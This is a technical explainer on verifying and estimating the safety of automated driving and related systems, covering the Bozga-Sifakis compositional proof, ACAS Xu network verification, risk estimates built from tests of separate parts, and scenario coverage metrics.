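Overtaking counts as two merges, one into the next lane and one back again.

To allow for vehicles it can't see, the autopilot behaves as if one were standing at the furthest visible point ahead and another were approaching at the speed limit from the furthest visible point on each joining road.

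Its calculations use a braking function, B(v), which gives the distance the vehicle needs to stop from speed v. The proof requires only that B(0) is zero and that B(v) increases with speed. If a car brakes at a constant rate b, then B(v) = v²/(2b). Braking at 4 m/s², it needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s (72 km/h) and 12.5 m from 10 m/s.

The same function shows whether a car can obey a speed limit further along the road. If a limit V begins d metres ahead, the car must satisfy B(v) ≤ d + B(V). In one of the paper's examples, a limit of 50 km/h begins in 40 m and the car can brake at 3.4 m/s². A car travelling at 60 km/h can slow down in time, but one at 90 km/h needs more than 60 m.

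At a merge or crossing, the vehicle drives in two phases. In the caution phase, it approaches at a speed from which it can still stop at the sign or traffic light. In the progress phase, it clears the junction as quickly as it can while remaining able to stop behind the vehicle ahead. It changes from caution to progress only when a clearance condition holds. For a car joining a main road from a yield sign, this condition is:

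V × T + B(V) ≤ d

Here V is the speed limit on the main road, T is the time the car needs to reach the merging point, and d is the approaching vehicle's distance from that point. If the condition holds, a driver approaching at the speed limit will still have room to stop when the car arrives.

Traffic lights need a different condition, because the light may turn yellow just after the car commits to crossing. Suppose the yellow light lasts 3 seconds and every light at the junction then stays red for 2 seconds. The car must be able to reach its light within 3 seconds and leave the junction within 5. At a steady 10 m/s, it can commit only if the light is at most 30 m away and the far side of the junction is at most 50 m away. The junction must also be clear of other vehicles.

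### A car joining a main road

A car is waiting at a yield sign 20 m before the merging point. It accelerates at 2.5 m/s², so it will reach that point in 4 seconds, travelling at 10 m/s. The main road has a limit of 20 m/s, and all vehicles can brake at 4 m/s². A van approaching at the limit would cover 80 m in those 4 seconds and need another 50 m to stop, so the car may pull out only if the van is at least 130 m from the merging point.

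The car must also be able to stop behind the traffic it is joining. It can accelerate all the way to the merging point only if the vehicle ahead is at least 12.5 m beyond that point. If that vehicle is closer, the car has to move off more slowly, T increases, and the van has to be even further away.

If a bend hides the main road beyond 100 m, the car always has to assume that a van is approaching from that distance, so it never meets the clearance condition and waits at the sign indefinitely. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns only safety and not whether the car reaches its destination. The road authority could reduce the main road's speed limit to 15 m/s, which would lower the required distance to about 88 m.

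### The proof

The proof gives each vehicle a free space, which is a stretch of its own route starting at its current position. The space ends at the first of these points:

- the obstacle that the vehicle is following, which is the sign or light in the caution phase and the vehicle ahead in the progress phase
- the point where the vehicle could stop if it were travelling at the current speed limit
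- the point where it could stop if it passed a later speed-limit sign at the new limit

A configuration is safe if the vehicle can stop within its free space and, when it has committed to a merge or crossing, its clearance condition still holds. The traffic system is in a safe state if every vehicle's configuration is safe. Bozga and Sifakis argue as follows.

1. **In a safe state, free spaces do not overlap.** One vehicle can't be inside another's free space, because that space ends at the nearest vehicle ahead. Two free spaces also can't meet where routes join. If the car has met its clearance condition, the van's free space ends before the merging point. At traffic lights, an overlap would require lights on conflicting routes to be non-red at the same time. At an all-way stop, each driver would have had to stop before the other.
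2. **A control step preserves safety when the type of configuration stays the same.** The autopilot chooses a speed from which the vehicle can still stop at the obstacle it is following. If the car is already pulling out, the time it needs to reach the merging point falls by at least the length of the step, and the van can't use up more than the corresponding distance, so the clearance condition continues to hold.
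3. **A control step also preserves safety when the type changes.** A car on an open road can already stop before the furthest point it sees. When a yield sign comes into view beyond that point, the car can therefore stop at the sign, and it begins the caution phase safely. When it leaves the junction, it returns to a road configuration, which has no clearance condition.
4. **Nothing intrudes during the step.** Steps 2 and 3 require that no new obstacle appears ahead within the distance the vehicle would need to stop from the speed limit. In a safe state this can't happen, because any vehicle that pulled out so close would have violated its own clearance condition.
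5. **No vehicles collide during the step.** Each vehicle stays inside the free space it had when the step began, and those spaces do not overlap.

If the traffic starts in a safe state, it will therefore be in a safe state after every control step of the journey. In the example, the van's free space is 50 m long and ends 80 m short of the merging point when the car pulls out. Four seconds later, the free space just reaches that point. The car is there by then, and the van starts to treat it as the vehicle ahead.

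The argument works for any number of vehicles and any map that satisfies its assumptions. Every route is a sequence of the same few types of driving situation, so nobody has to list the possible routes. This is an advantage over testing, where the number of scenarios grows with every new junction.

The proof also avoids much of the difficulty with boundaries. The paper has six driving policies, one each for open roads, merging at a yield sign, changing lanes, crossing at a yield sign, crossing at traffic lights and crossing at an all-way stop. Six policies allow 30 possible changes from one to another. Bozga and Sifakis assume that a stretch of ordinary road separates the junctions, so every change is to or from the open-road policy, which leaves only ten.

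The paper gives a policy for lane changes, but its table of safety conditions and case-by-case arguments cover only yield signs, traffic lights and all-way stops. Changing lanes resembles merging, so a similar proof may be possible. However, the proof assumes that merging points are well separated, and drivers can change lanes almost anywhere. Since overtaking consists of two lane changes, the published proof doesn't fully support the claim that the method covers overtaking.

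### Comparing the assumptions with real roads

Bozga and Sifakis describe their additional assumptions as "mild". Some are, but real roads often violate others.

For example, the proof requires junctions to be separated so that a vehicle never has more than one merge, crossing or junction entrance in view ahead, but a driver on a straight city street can often see several. Motorway entrances may also lead straight into an exit lane. In these places, a car may have to start giving way at a second junction before it has cleared the first, which step 3 of the proof doesn't allow. Designers could make the car treat the second junction as the end of its view, which should work if there is room to stop between the two. Otherwise, they would have to treat the pair as one larger junction and prove a new policy for it.

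The proof assumes that visibility doesn't retract, meaning that the furthest point a vehicle can see doesn't move back towards it. Fog can easily violate this assumption. On an open road, however, the proof needs the car to see only as far as its stopping distance from the speed limit. With a limit of 20 m/s and the same brakes as before, visibility could fall from 100 m to 60 m without affecting the guarantee. If it fell to 30 m, a car travelling at the limit couldn't stop within the distance it could see. Merging is more sensitive to lost visibility. If a lorry blocks a car's view of the main road while the car is pulling out, the car has to assume that a vehicle is approaching just behind the lorry, and its clearance condition may fail even though the road is empty.

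Speed limits must not rise as vehicles approach a junction, because the clearance condition uses the limit at the approaching vehicle's current position. At the edge of a village, for example, the van might be in a 20 m/s zone when the car pulls out but enter a 25 m/s zone before the merging point. To be safe, the car would have to use the higher limit, which increases the required distance from 130 m to about 178 m. If the map is accurate, the car can easily fix this by using the highest limit anywhere on the approach, but it will then wait longer for a gap.

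The control cycle must be short enough that a vehicle can't travel further than its stopping distance in one cycle. For a minimum speed limit of 5 km/h and braking of 3.4 m/s², the paper gives a maximum of 200 milliseconds. Better brakes require a shorter cycle, about 100 milliseconds at 0.7 g, but a vehicle's computer should still manage this.

The braking function is a bigger problem than the cycle time. If the brakes take half a second to respond, a car travelling at 20 m/s covers another 10 m, and B(v) must include this distance. B(v) also depends on grip, so the autopilot must still identify the road surface, as it would to select a micro-ODD. The clearance condition depends on how well the approaching vehicle can brake, so the autopilot needs that information too. A loaded lorry may need much more than 50 m to stop.

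The proof also assumes that perception works. If the perception module's errors are small and have a known limit, designers can add a margin to the clearance condition. For example, if distances may be wrong by up to 10 m, the car could require a gap of 140 m. But no margin would help if the module misses the van altogether, because the autopilot would correctly calculate from the faulty data that the road is clear and pull out in front of the van.

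The theorem's least realistic assumption is that every vehicle follows the policies. An automated car will share the road with people who speed, look at their phones and cut in. Suppose the van in the example is 130 m away but travelling at 25 m/s. When the car reaches the merging point, the van is 30 m behind and needs about 78 m to stop. The vehicles don't collide if the van's driver brakes immediately, because the car is moving away, but the van hits the car if the driver looks away for two seconds first.

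Part of the result still holds in mixed traffic. Steps 2 and 3 are about one vehicle at a time, so a car that follows the policies stays in a safe configuration as long as nobody intrudes on it. It can also stop in time if the vehicle ahead stops instantly, because it always leaves its full stopping distance. At 25 m/s and 0.7 g, this is about 46 m, compared with 18 m under the RSS formula. The larger gap protects the car from a danger that RSS leaves out, but it reduces permissiveness and gives other drivers more room to cut in.

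The only obstacles in the model are vehicles and signals, so it leaves out pedestrians and cyclists. The paper also leaves U-turns, parking, and roads that have width as well as length for later work. The theorem's "any possible scenario" therefore covers only scenarios in which vehicles move forward along mapped routes. A town considering the hospital shuttle would need at least one more type of configuration, for pedestrian crossings.

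### Using the three types to choose tests

Bozga and Sifakis also left implementation and simulation to future work. In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) later used the same division to test existing autopilots: the open-source systems Apollo and Autoware, and those built into the simulators Carla and LGSVL. They concentrated on the change from caution to progress. In each test, they chose positions and speeds from which a safe response was difficult but possible, so a crash would be the autopilot's fault.

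They found major defects in all four systems, including accidents, software failures and breaches of traffic rules. The accidents happened mainly because the autopilots overestimated what the vehicle could do when they moved from approaching a junction to crossing it. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) then applied the method to four end-to-end systems, InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive. These also had accidents and broke traffic rules, and some took the wrong route or left the road. The Carla Leaderboard, a standard benchmark, was worse than the method at detecting such hazards.

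These experiments support the idea that the change from caution to progress is a good place to look for faults. They do not test the theorem, because none of the eight autopilots was built from the policies in the proof.

Passing the tests would be weaker evidence than failing them. The researchers rank one test as harder than another if, whenever a safe response to the first exists, one also exists for the second. But a particular autopilot may still fail to find the second response. A learned system could handle a fast van at 130 m and then fail with a slower one because the sun is low behind it. So even if an end-to-end system passes the hardest test of each type, developers can't use the theorem to conclude that it is safe.

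### Assume-guarantee contracts

The proof is an example of reasoning with assume-guarantee contracts, in which each component's guarantee depends on an assumption about its surroundings. To combine components, engineers check that some components' guarantees satisfy other components' assumptions. Any assumption that no guarantee satisfies becomes a condition on the environment.

In the merging example, the car guarantees that it will not pull out unless the van has room to stop, and assumes that the van will keep to the speed limit. The van guarantees that it will keep to the limit and be able to stop within its free space, and assumes that nobody will pull out inside that space. Each guarantee depends on the other, but the argument avoids circularity by moving forward in time. The traffic starts in a safe state, and what each vehicle does in the next control step depends only on how the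 others have behaved so far.

Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers*, use contracts to divide the system instead of the environment. One controller manages speed and distance, and another keeps the car in its lane. The lane-keeping controller can't guarantee this at every speed. On a bend with a radius of 100 m, the tyres need to provide a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s² at 20 m/s but 9 m/s² at 30 m/s, which is more than most roads allow. The speed controller therefore has to guarantee a suitable speed, which the lane-keeping controller can then assume.

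For each controller, Nenchev and colleagues calculate a set of states in which the controller can keep the car indefinitely if it starts there. They then check whether the program code ever takes the car out of that set. Like Bozga and Sifakis, they have to look only one step ahead, because if every step from a safe state ends in a safe state, the length of the journey doesn't matter. They could check both conventional controllers and neural networks within minutes.

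Contracts can also help developers specify an ODD. Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2022), in *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic*, consider a car that drives itself within one lane. A main controller requests an acceleration, and a simpler safety controller changes the request if necessary. The safety controller must ensure that the car never exceeds a critical speed at or beyond a critical position, such as zero speed at a red light. The main controller can use any algorithm, including a learned one, because the proof holds for any acceleration it requests within fixed limits.

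Selvaraj and colleagues used a theorem-proving program to analyse five versions of this design. They found that the designers needed to state certain assumptions, such as how hard the car can brake and how often the controller runs. An ODD defined only as "up to 100 km/h in Gothenburg during the day" includes neither. If the proof depends on a certain braking capability, developers have a precise reason to put slippery roads in a separate part or exclude them.

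Researchers at MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL) apply contracts directly to the environment. They build a library of verified road pieces, such as junctions and road segments, and use contracts to join them into networks. A developer can then reuse a result about one junction instead of verifying the whole network again. The contracts have to include the speeds and positions at which vehicles pass from one piece to the next, since a controller that handles a bend safely at 10 m/s may not if the previous piece lets the vehicle enter at 20 m/s.

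### Parts that succeed only with some probability

Learned components rarely come with absolute guarantees, so some researchers combine probabilities instead. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) studied a system that uses a camera and a neural network to steer an aircraft along a taxiway. The network estimated the aircraft's heading correctly in 91.25% of images in bright light but only 53.87% in the dark. An average over all the images would describe neither condition well, so they built separate models for bright and dark conditions.

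They summarised each period of taxiing in two parts. A vector b gives the probability of an error, such as drifting too far from the centreline, for each starting position. A matrix A gives the probabilities of ending in each of the other positions. If one period follows another, the summary of the two together is:

A = A₁A₂ and b = b₁ + A₁b₂

The second formula adds the risk in the first period to the risk in the second, weighted by how likely the aircraft is to finish the first period in each position. In an invented example, an aircraft starts on the centreline in bright light and has a 1% chance of an error, a 95% chance of finishing on the centreline and a 4% chance of finishing to one side. It then enters a dark section, where the chance of an error is 5% from the centreline and 40% from the side. The total risk is 1% + 0.95 × 5% + 0.04 × 40%, or 7.35%. Assuming that the aircraft always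 entered the dark section on the centreline would give 5.95%.

Watson and colleagues also derived rules that put an upper limit on the total risk when nobody knows in advance how often or in what order the conditions will change. These rules are useful for an aircraft that passes repeatedly between light and shade. The aircraft doesn't have to recognise which condition it is in, because its controller behaves the same way in both. However, in the model, each error depends only on the current position and lighting. If a confusing mark on the taxiway causes the network to make errors in many successive images, those errors will occur together and the true risk may be higher than calculated.

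Compositional reinforcement learning uses similar reasoning for systems that learn separate subtasks by trial and error. If a robot completes each of three subtasks with probability at least 0.99, from every state in which the previous subtask may leave it, then it completes all three with probability at least 0.99³, or about 0.97. The condition about starting states is essential because a robot that has learned to go through a doorway from directly in front may fail if the previous subtask leaves it at an angle.

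The same problem affected a driving experiment by Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026) in *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*. They estimated probabilities for whole routes from simulations of separate road pieces. One estimate was wrong by 0.116 because cars entered a piece in different states from those used to start its simulations.

### The ACAS Xu networks

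Work on ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, shows that much can be true of the separate parts without the whole being safe. ACAS Xu tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft (the intruder). It can advise a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or report "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed. An early design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 GB, and this size was a concern on certified aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 MB.

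This prototype had 45 networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The division was therefore based on both the environment (the time) and the system's own state (the previous advisory). The designers replaced a single network with 45 to make the system respond faster, not to support a safety argument.

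Katz and colleagues checked these networks with the method they introduced in *Reluplex* (2017). For each property, their program searched a continuous range of inputs for any that violated it. If it found none, the property held for every input in the range, including those between the points a tester might try. The table summarises the ten properties they checked.

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
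|---|---|---|
| "Clear of conflict" scores well when the intruder is distant and much slower | 45 | Held in 41, no answer in 4 |
| "Clear of conflict" is never the worst option in similar conditions | 36 | Held in 1, failed in 35 |
| The network never reports "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead (two properties) | 42 for each | Held in all |
| The network gives consistent advice in a particular range of inputs (six properties) | 1 for each | 4 held, 1 failed, 1 had no answer |

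The 35 failures in the second row were acceptable, because the networks were designed to favour their previous advice. The failure in the last row was a real disagreement with the original table, and the researchers planned to retrain that network. *Reluplex* advanced the checking of neural networks, but the properties it checked concerned single pieces of advice, so it did not establish whether an aircraft that followed the advice would avoid a collision.

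Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, studied that question by analysing the networks together with the movement of the aircraft. They made the task easier for the system by assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed every instruction immediately and an intruder that flew in a straight line at constant speed. They counted an encounter as unsafe if the two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

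Their method divides the possible states into small cells and rounds the networks' inputs to match. It works backwards from all the unsafe states, one second at a time, to check whether an encounter that began outside the system's range of about 18.5 km can lead to any of them. If it finds such a path, the researchers replay it on the original networks without rounding. Within a minute, they found encounters that were unsafe both with and without rounding.

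In one of these, the system ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the aircraft was flying too slowly to get out of the way. In another, a fast intruder was approaching from behind and the aircraft was already moving clear of its path, but the system turned the aircraft back into that path. Such cases were rare among random encounters. The researchers found an average of 17 in every 1.5 million simulations with both aircraft at the same altitude, and about one in every 21 million when the altitudes differed at the start.

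The two sets of results are consistent. A network that never reports "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead will always order a turn, but the turn may come too late, or the next network may reverse it. The earlier properties included nothing like steps 2 and 3 of the driving proof, which show that a safe state under one policy always leads to a safe state under the next. Without such steps, even complete and correct results about the individual networks would not have shown that the aircraft stayed apart.

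Bak and Tran do not show that dividing the system into 45 networks caused the unsafe encounters, and a single network might have had the same faults. In one case, the likely cause was an unintended boundary in how the intruder's direction is represented. The networks receive it as an angle between −180° and 180°, so when an intruder passes directly behind the aircraft, the angle jumps from one extreme to the other although the intruder's position has barely changed. The angle made this jump a few seconds before the two aircraft met, and the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right one.

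When Bak and Tran considered only aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, they proved that the version with rounded inputs was safe, checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. But those speeds, roughly 1,100 to 1,300 km/h, are faster than an airliner normally flies. At 964 feet per second, just below that range, they found an unsafe encounter in the original system.

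## Estimating the risk of the whole from tests of the parts

Few developers can prove that a vehicle is safe in every part of its environment. Most have test results instead, such as one crash rate for dry motorways and another for city streets, and they have to combine these into an estimate for the whole. The basic formula is simple:

R = e₁r₁ + e₂r₂ + … + eₙrₙ

Here R is the total risk per kilometre, eᵢ is the exposure to part i (its share of the distance driven) and rᵢ is the risk per kilometre in that part. Suppose a vehicle has 0.2 crashes per million km on dry motorways, 1 on wet motorways and 2 on city streets. A test fleet that does 60%, 10% and 30% of its driving in these parts will have 0.12 + 0.10 + 0.60 = 0.82 crashes per million km. If customers' shares are 20%, 5% and 75%, the rate rises to 1.59, although the risk within each part is unchanged.

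### When the formula holds

The parts must cover all of the driving without overlapping, the developers must know the exposures, and the tests in each part must be representative of driving there.

Overlap is common when the parts are types of scenario. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) uses ten motorway categories, and more than one can occur at once, as when the car ahead slows down while another car overtakes. If a crash happens then, adding up the crashes in each category counts it twice. Developers can avoid this by assigning each crash to one category or by making the combination a separate part.

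Developers usually estimate exposure from driving data. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) describes how to label what vehicles are doing, search the recordings for combinations of labels that make up a scenario, and count how many times each scenario occurs per hour. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) also gives each specific version of a scenario its own probability, so a gentle cut-in counts for more than a violent one if it happens more often.

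Exposure depends partly on the vehicle. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) makes this point about an earlier study, which took its exposure figures from experienced drivers on a set route. An automated car that leaves longer gaps than these drivers will probably have more cars cut in front of it, so the study's figure for cut-ins would be too low for that car.

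*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives a simple example of unrepresentative testing. An image classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%, while another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there would be 90.7%. Either tester could have calculated this by weighting the separate accuracies for cats and dogs by that ratio. But weighting can't correct for tests that are unrepresentative within a part. If all the wet-motorway tests took place in drizzle, the developers would still have no evidence about heavy rain.

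Crashes also differ in severity. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) therefore multiplies the exposure to each scenario by the probability of a crash and the consequences of that crash, then adds the results over the whole ODD. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) breaks the calculation into four steps: how often the scenario occurs, how likely the vehicle is to behave wrongly in it, how likely that behaviour is to cause a collision, and how likely the collision is to injure someone.

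Multiplying averages in this way can underestimate risk. Suppose half of all encounters with pedestrians happen at night. The vehicle makes a mistake in 1.8 of every 1,000 encounters at night and 0.2 of every 1,000 by day, and its mistakes lead to a collision 18% of the time at night and 2% by day. Multiplying the simple averages, 1 in 1,000 and 10%, gives one collision in 10,000 encounters. The true rate is 1.64 in 10,000, because mistakes are more common at night, when they are also more likely to cause a collision. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* recommends either using cautious estimates or splitting such a scenario into smaller ones.

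### The cost of separate claims

Splitting the evidence makes each claim weaker. If failures happen independently and at a constant rate r per kilometre, the chance of driving N kilometres without one is e^(−rN), which falls to 5% when rN is about 3. Developers who see no failures in N kilometres can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/N. To show that the rate is below one failure per 10 million km, they need 30 million km without a failure. ISO 21448, the international standard on hazards from a system's limitations rather than from faults, gives an example of this calculation (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*).

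Suppose the developers divide the N kilometres equally among ten equally common parts and again see no failures. Each part has N/10 kilometres of evidence, so each bound is 30/N. The weighted sum of the ten bounds is also 30/N, ten times the original figure.

Confidence that all ten bounds are correct is also lower than confidence in any one of them. Each has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 50%, or about 40% if the ten sets of tests are independent. To be 95% confident in all ten, the developers would need 99.5% confidence in each, which raises each bound to about 53/N.

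However, adding up the bounds gives a very pessimistic estimate of the total. If the true overall rate were 30/N, the chance of seeing no failures in N kilometres would be about 1 in 10 trillion. When the test distance in each part is proportional to its exposure, the developers can ignore the division and use 3/N as the bound for the whole. The extra testing is needed to claim that every part is safe, which is a stronger claim than that the total risk is low.

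The calculation also works when the proportions differ between testing and use. If nᵢ is the failure-free distance in part i, the 95% bound on the total rate is 3 times the largest value of eᵢ/nᵢ. For example, if a test fleet does 10% of its driving in the wet but customers do 30%, the bound rises from 3/N to 9/N. If the fleet never drove in the wet, the calculation gives no bound, however far the fleet drove in the dry.

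Making a separate claim about each part makes it harder for even a good system to pass. Suppose a vehicle's true failure rate is a tenth of the permitted rate in every part. It has a 74% chance of passing a single test that allows no failures. If it must pass a test of the same length in each of ten parts, its chance of passing all ten is 5%. Betschinske and colleagues point out that developers can't simply extend this kind of test after a failure, because doing so would make it easier for an unsafe system to pass. They could plan from the start to allow a few failures, but each test would then have to be longer.

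Even so, an overall figure is sometimes not enough. In one of Wiesbrock's examples, a train is allowed to overlook at most one in 100 million people on the track. It overlooks one in 10 billion light-skinned people and two in 100 million dark-skinned people. If the two groups are equally common, the average is close enough to the limit to pass, but the system is clearly unacceptable, so it needs a separate test for each group.

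Setting a limit for each part doesn't control the total risk either. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* proposes a maximum amount of harm per hour of vehicle use for each type of scenario. If 50 types each just met the limit, together they would cause 50 times that much harm. Splitting cut-ins into daytime and night-time types would also double the harm they were allowed to cause. Developers therefore need to set an overall limit first and divide it among the parts.

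### When division pays

Dividing the environment can save a lot of testing if evidence for some parts is easier to obtain. Suppose the overall limit is one crash per 10 million km, and a proof covers 90% of the driving. If the risk in the proven part is negligible, the other 10% can have one crash per million km without exceeding the overall limit. The developers then need 3 million failure-free km in that part instead of 30 million overall. They would still have to add the risk that the proof's assumptions fail or that the vehicle misidentifies which part it is in.

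Testing rare, dangerous conditions more often than they occur can also help. Suppose a vehicle has one crash per million km in ordinary conditions and 100 times that rate on ice, which makes up 1% of its driving. Ice then accounts for about half the total risk. If the developers do 9% of their testing on ice instead of 1%, they can estimate the total just as precisely with about 40% less driving. This only works if the ice on their test track resembles the ice on real roads. The best split also depends on the crash rates, which the developers don't know in advance.

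Developers can also reuse separate results. When the vehicle enters a city with more rain, they can change the exposures and recalculate the total without repeating every test. Wiesbrock gives a similar method for old test results. A tester assigns each case to a class of conditions and weights it by how common that class is in the new environment. The old tests must include every class that matters, and the tester has to recalculate the confidence of the result because a few rare cases may now account for most of the total weight.

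None of these savings removes the need for road testing. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce the distance developers must drive and concluded that all had substantial shortcomings. They found no alternative that could fully replace driving on real roads.

### Separating obstacles from the system that detects them

A more ambitious method estimates how often a dangerous situation occurs separately from how well the vehicle handles it. Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2021), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, illustrate this with a car that drives at constant speed along a straight road and has to stop for stationary obstacles. The expected number of collisions is:

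expected collisions = probability of hitting an obstacle × expected number of obstacles

The number of obstacles depends on the ODD, while the probability of hitting one depends on the car's perception and brakes, so developers can measure the two in different ways. Suppose they want to show with 95% confidence that the car has less than one collision per 10 million km. A direct test would take 30 million km without a collision. Instead, they could count obstacles using ordinary cars with cameras. If these cars recorded 80 obstacles in a million km, the developers could be 97.5% confident that the true rate was below one per 10,000 km. To meet the target, the car could then hit at most one obstacle in 1,000, and about 3,700 encounters without a collision would show this with 97.5% confidence. Together, the two results would support the claim with at least 95% confidence.

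The million kilometres of recording and 3,700 encounters would cost far less than the direct test. The developers only have to repeat the count if the car later moves to a road with more obstacles, and only the encounters if they change the perception system. However, the obstacles in the tests must resemble those on the road, because a car that stops for 3,700 cardboard boxes may still hit a dark tyre.

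The perception system's errors can also be correlated. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, estimates the distance ahead ten times a second, and has 20 m in which to begin braking, so it gets ten chances to detect the obstacle. If it had a 10% chance of missing the obstacle each time and the errors were independent, it would miss all ten times in only one in 10 billion encounters. But errors in successive images tend to occur together, as on the taxiway, and in the worst case the car misses the obstacle in all ten images in 10% of encounters.

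Vaicenavicius and colleagues handle such uncertainty by assuming the worst when they want to show that a vehicle is safe, and the best when they want to show that it is unsafe. There may be a wide range in between where developers can't show either. Vaicenavicius and colleagues present their car as a teaching example and don't claim that it is realistic. For instance, it can safely brake for imaginary obstacles because no one is driving behind it. On a real road, unnecessary braking can cause rear-end collisions, the main hazard that Betschinske and colleagues analyse.

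ISO 21448 has adopted the method, and researchers have since applied it to false alarms in automatic emergency braking. False alarms are rare, so measuring their rate directly takes a long time. Developers can instead measure how often the system wrongly predicts a collision and how often such a prediction makes it brake. They could save more time by feeding recordings from older vehicles into the new system. Betschinske and colleagues say that developers would first have to show that the old recordings produce the same mix of false predictions as new ones, and that nobody has yet established how to do this.

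### Dividing the inputs into small cells

The parts can also be much smaller than "wet motorway". Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, divide the possible inputs to a neural network into small cells and use the same formula to calculate the probability that it will misclassify the next input. The exposure is then the probability that an input falls in a given cell. Their method has four steps:

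1. Find the smallest distance between two known inputs with different correct answers, and make the cells smaller than this. Each cell should then have only one correct answer.
2. Estimate the probability of each cell from data about how people will use the system.
3. Test random inputs within each cell and record the share that the network gets wrong.
4. Multiply each cell's error rate by its probability and add up the results.

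If a cell contains no known inputs, the researchers take the network's most common answer there as correct, which assumes that the network is usually right. If a cell contains known inputs with different answers, they assume that the network is always wrong there.

They tried the method on three artificial sets of points on a square and two standard image sets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small colour pictures). The table compares the ordinary error on test data with the average error across cells, before and after weighting by probability.

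| Data | Cells tested | Ordinary test error | Unweighted average of cells | Weighted average of cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points, main example | 62,500 | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Points, sparse data | 62,500 | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Points, dense data | 250,000 | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | 170,000 | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR10 | 23,000 | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

In the main example, weighting raises the error by about two-thirds because the network makes most of its mistakes near the middle of the square, where inputs are most common. For MNIST, weighting lowers the error by about two-thirds. Developers who treated every cell as equally important would therefore underestimate the error in the main example and overestimate it for MNIST. For both sets of images, the weighted error is higher than the ordinary test error because the method also tests slightly altered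 versions of each image, and the networks performed badly on these.

Zhao and colleagues report a 97.5% upper bound of 0.4899% for the main example, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. This bound fits their formula only if the figures they list as variances are really standard deviations. If they are variances, the bound is about 0.88%. The calculation also treats the estimates for different cells as independent, which the researchers admit is hard to justify. They give no upper bounds for the images.

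The main obstacle is the number of cells. With ten divisions in each dimension, two dimensions give 100 cells and eight give 100 million. Zhao and colleagues therefore compressed the images into 8 or 16 dimensions and tested only the most common cells. They suggest continuing until the tested cells cover, for example, 99% of expected inputs, and assuming that the network always fails in the rest. This assumption adds one percentage point to the estimated error rate, so the method cannot show that a system fails less than once in a million times.

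Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, instead test a random sample of cells. On MNIST, a few cells accounted for much of the total weight, so the upper bounds remained fairly loose. Training the networks on deliberately altered images reduced the estimated error, but also somewhat reduced ordinary accuracy on CIFAR10. Dong and colleagues also applied the approach to a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and cables. They first derived a reliability target for its object detector from the hazards of the whole mission, which is necessary because a misclassified input doesn't always cause an accident.

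### Measuring coverage of scenarios

None of these estimates includes a condition that nobody tested, so developers also need to know what their data leave out. They can't simply calculate the share of possible scenarios that they have tested, because the number is "virtually infinite", as Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021) put it in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, a review of 86 papers. De Gelder and colleagues avoid this problem by counting categories of scenario, such as a cut-in, and tags that describe details, such as a lorry in the next lane. Their main measure is:

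coverage = sum of min(n, N) over all combinations of tag and category / (n × number of tags × number of categories)

N is the number of recorded scenarios with a given tag and category, and n is the number the developers want. Extra examples of a common combination don't make up for missing examples of a rare one.

The researchers applied this to drone recordings of more than 40,000 km of driving at six places on German motorways. They treated each of 109,986 vehicles in turn as the automated one, and found over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories. The 18 tags gave 180 combinations. Every combination had at least ten examples, so coverage was 100% for n = 10. For n = 100, nine combinations had too few examples and coverage was about 97%. The rarest combination had only 12 examples. In these, the vehicle treated as automated changed lane with another vehicle behind it in the adjacent lane,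 while a vehicle nearby moved to the right.

This result is useful for deciding what data to collect next, but 100% coverage doesn't show that a vehicle is safe. If a system handled all ten examples of a combination correctly, its true failure rate there could still be as high as 26%. The tags also described only the vehicles and their movements, so complete coverage of them doesn't show whether the data include driving in snow.

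De Gelder and colleagues also found that about 75% of the recorded time belonged to at least one scenario. The rest was mostly time when a vehicle had no other vehicle near enough to fit any category. Adding a category for having no vehicle ahead would raise the figure to 100% without any new data, as would a single category called "driving on a motorway". False detections can also raise it, because the measure counts a moment as covered even if the software identified the wrong scenario.

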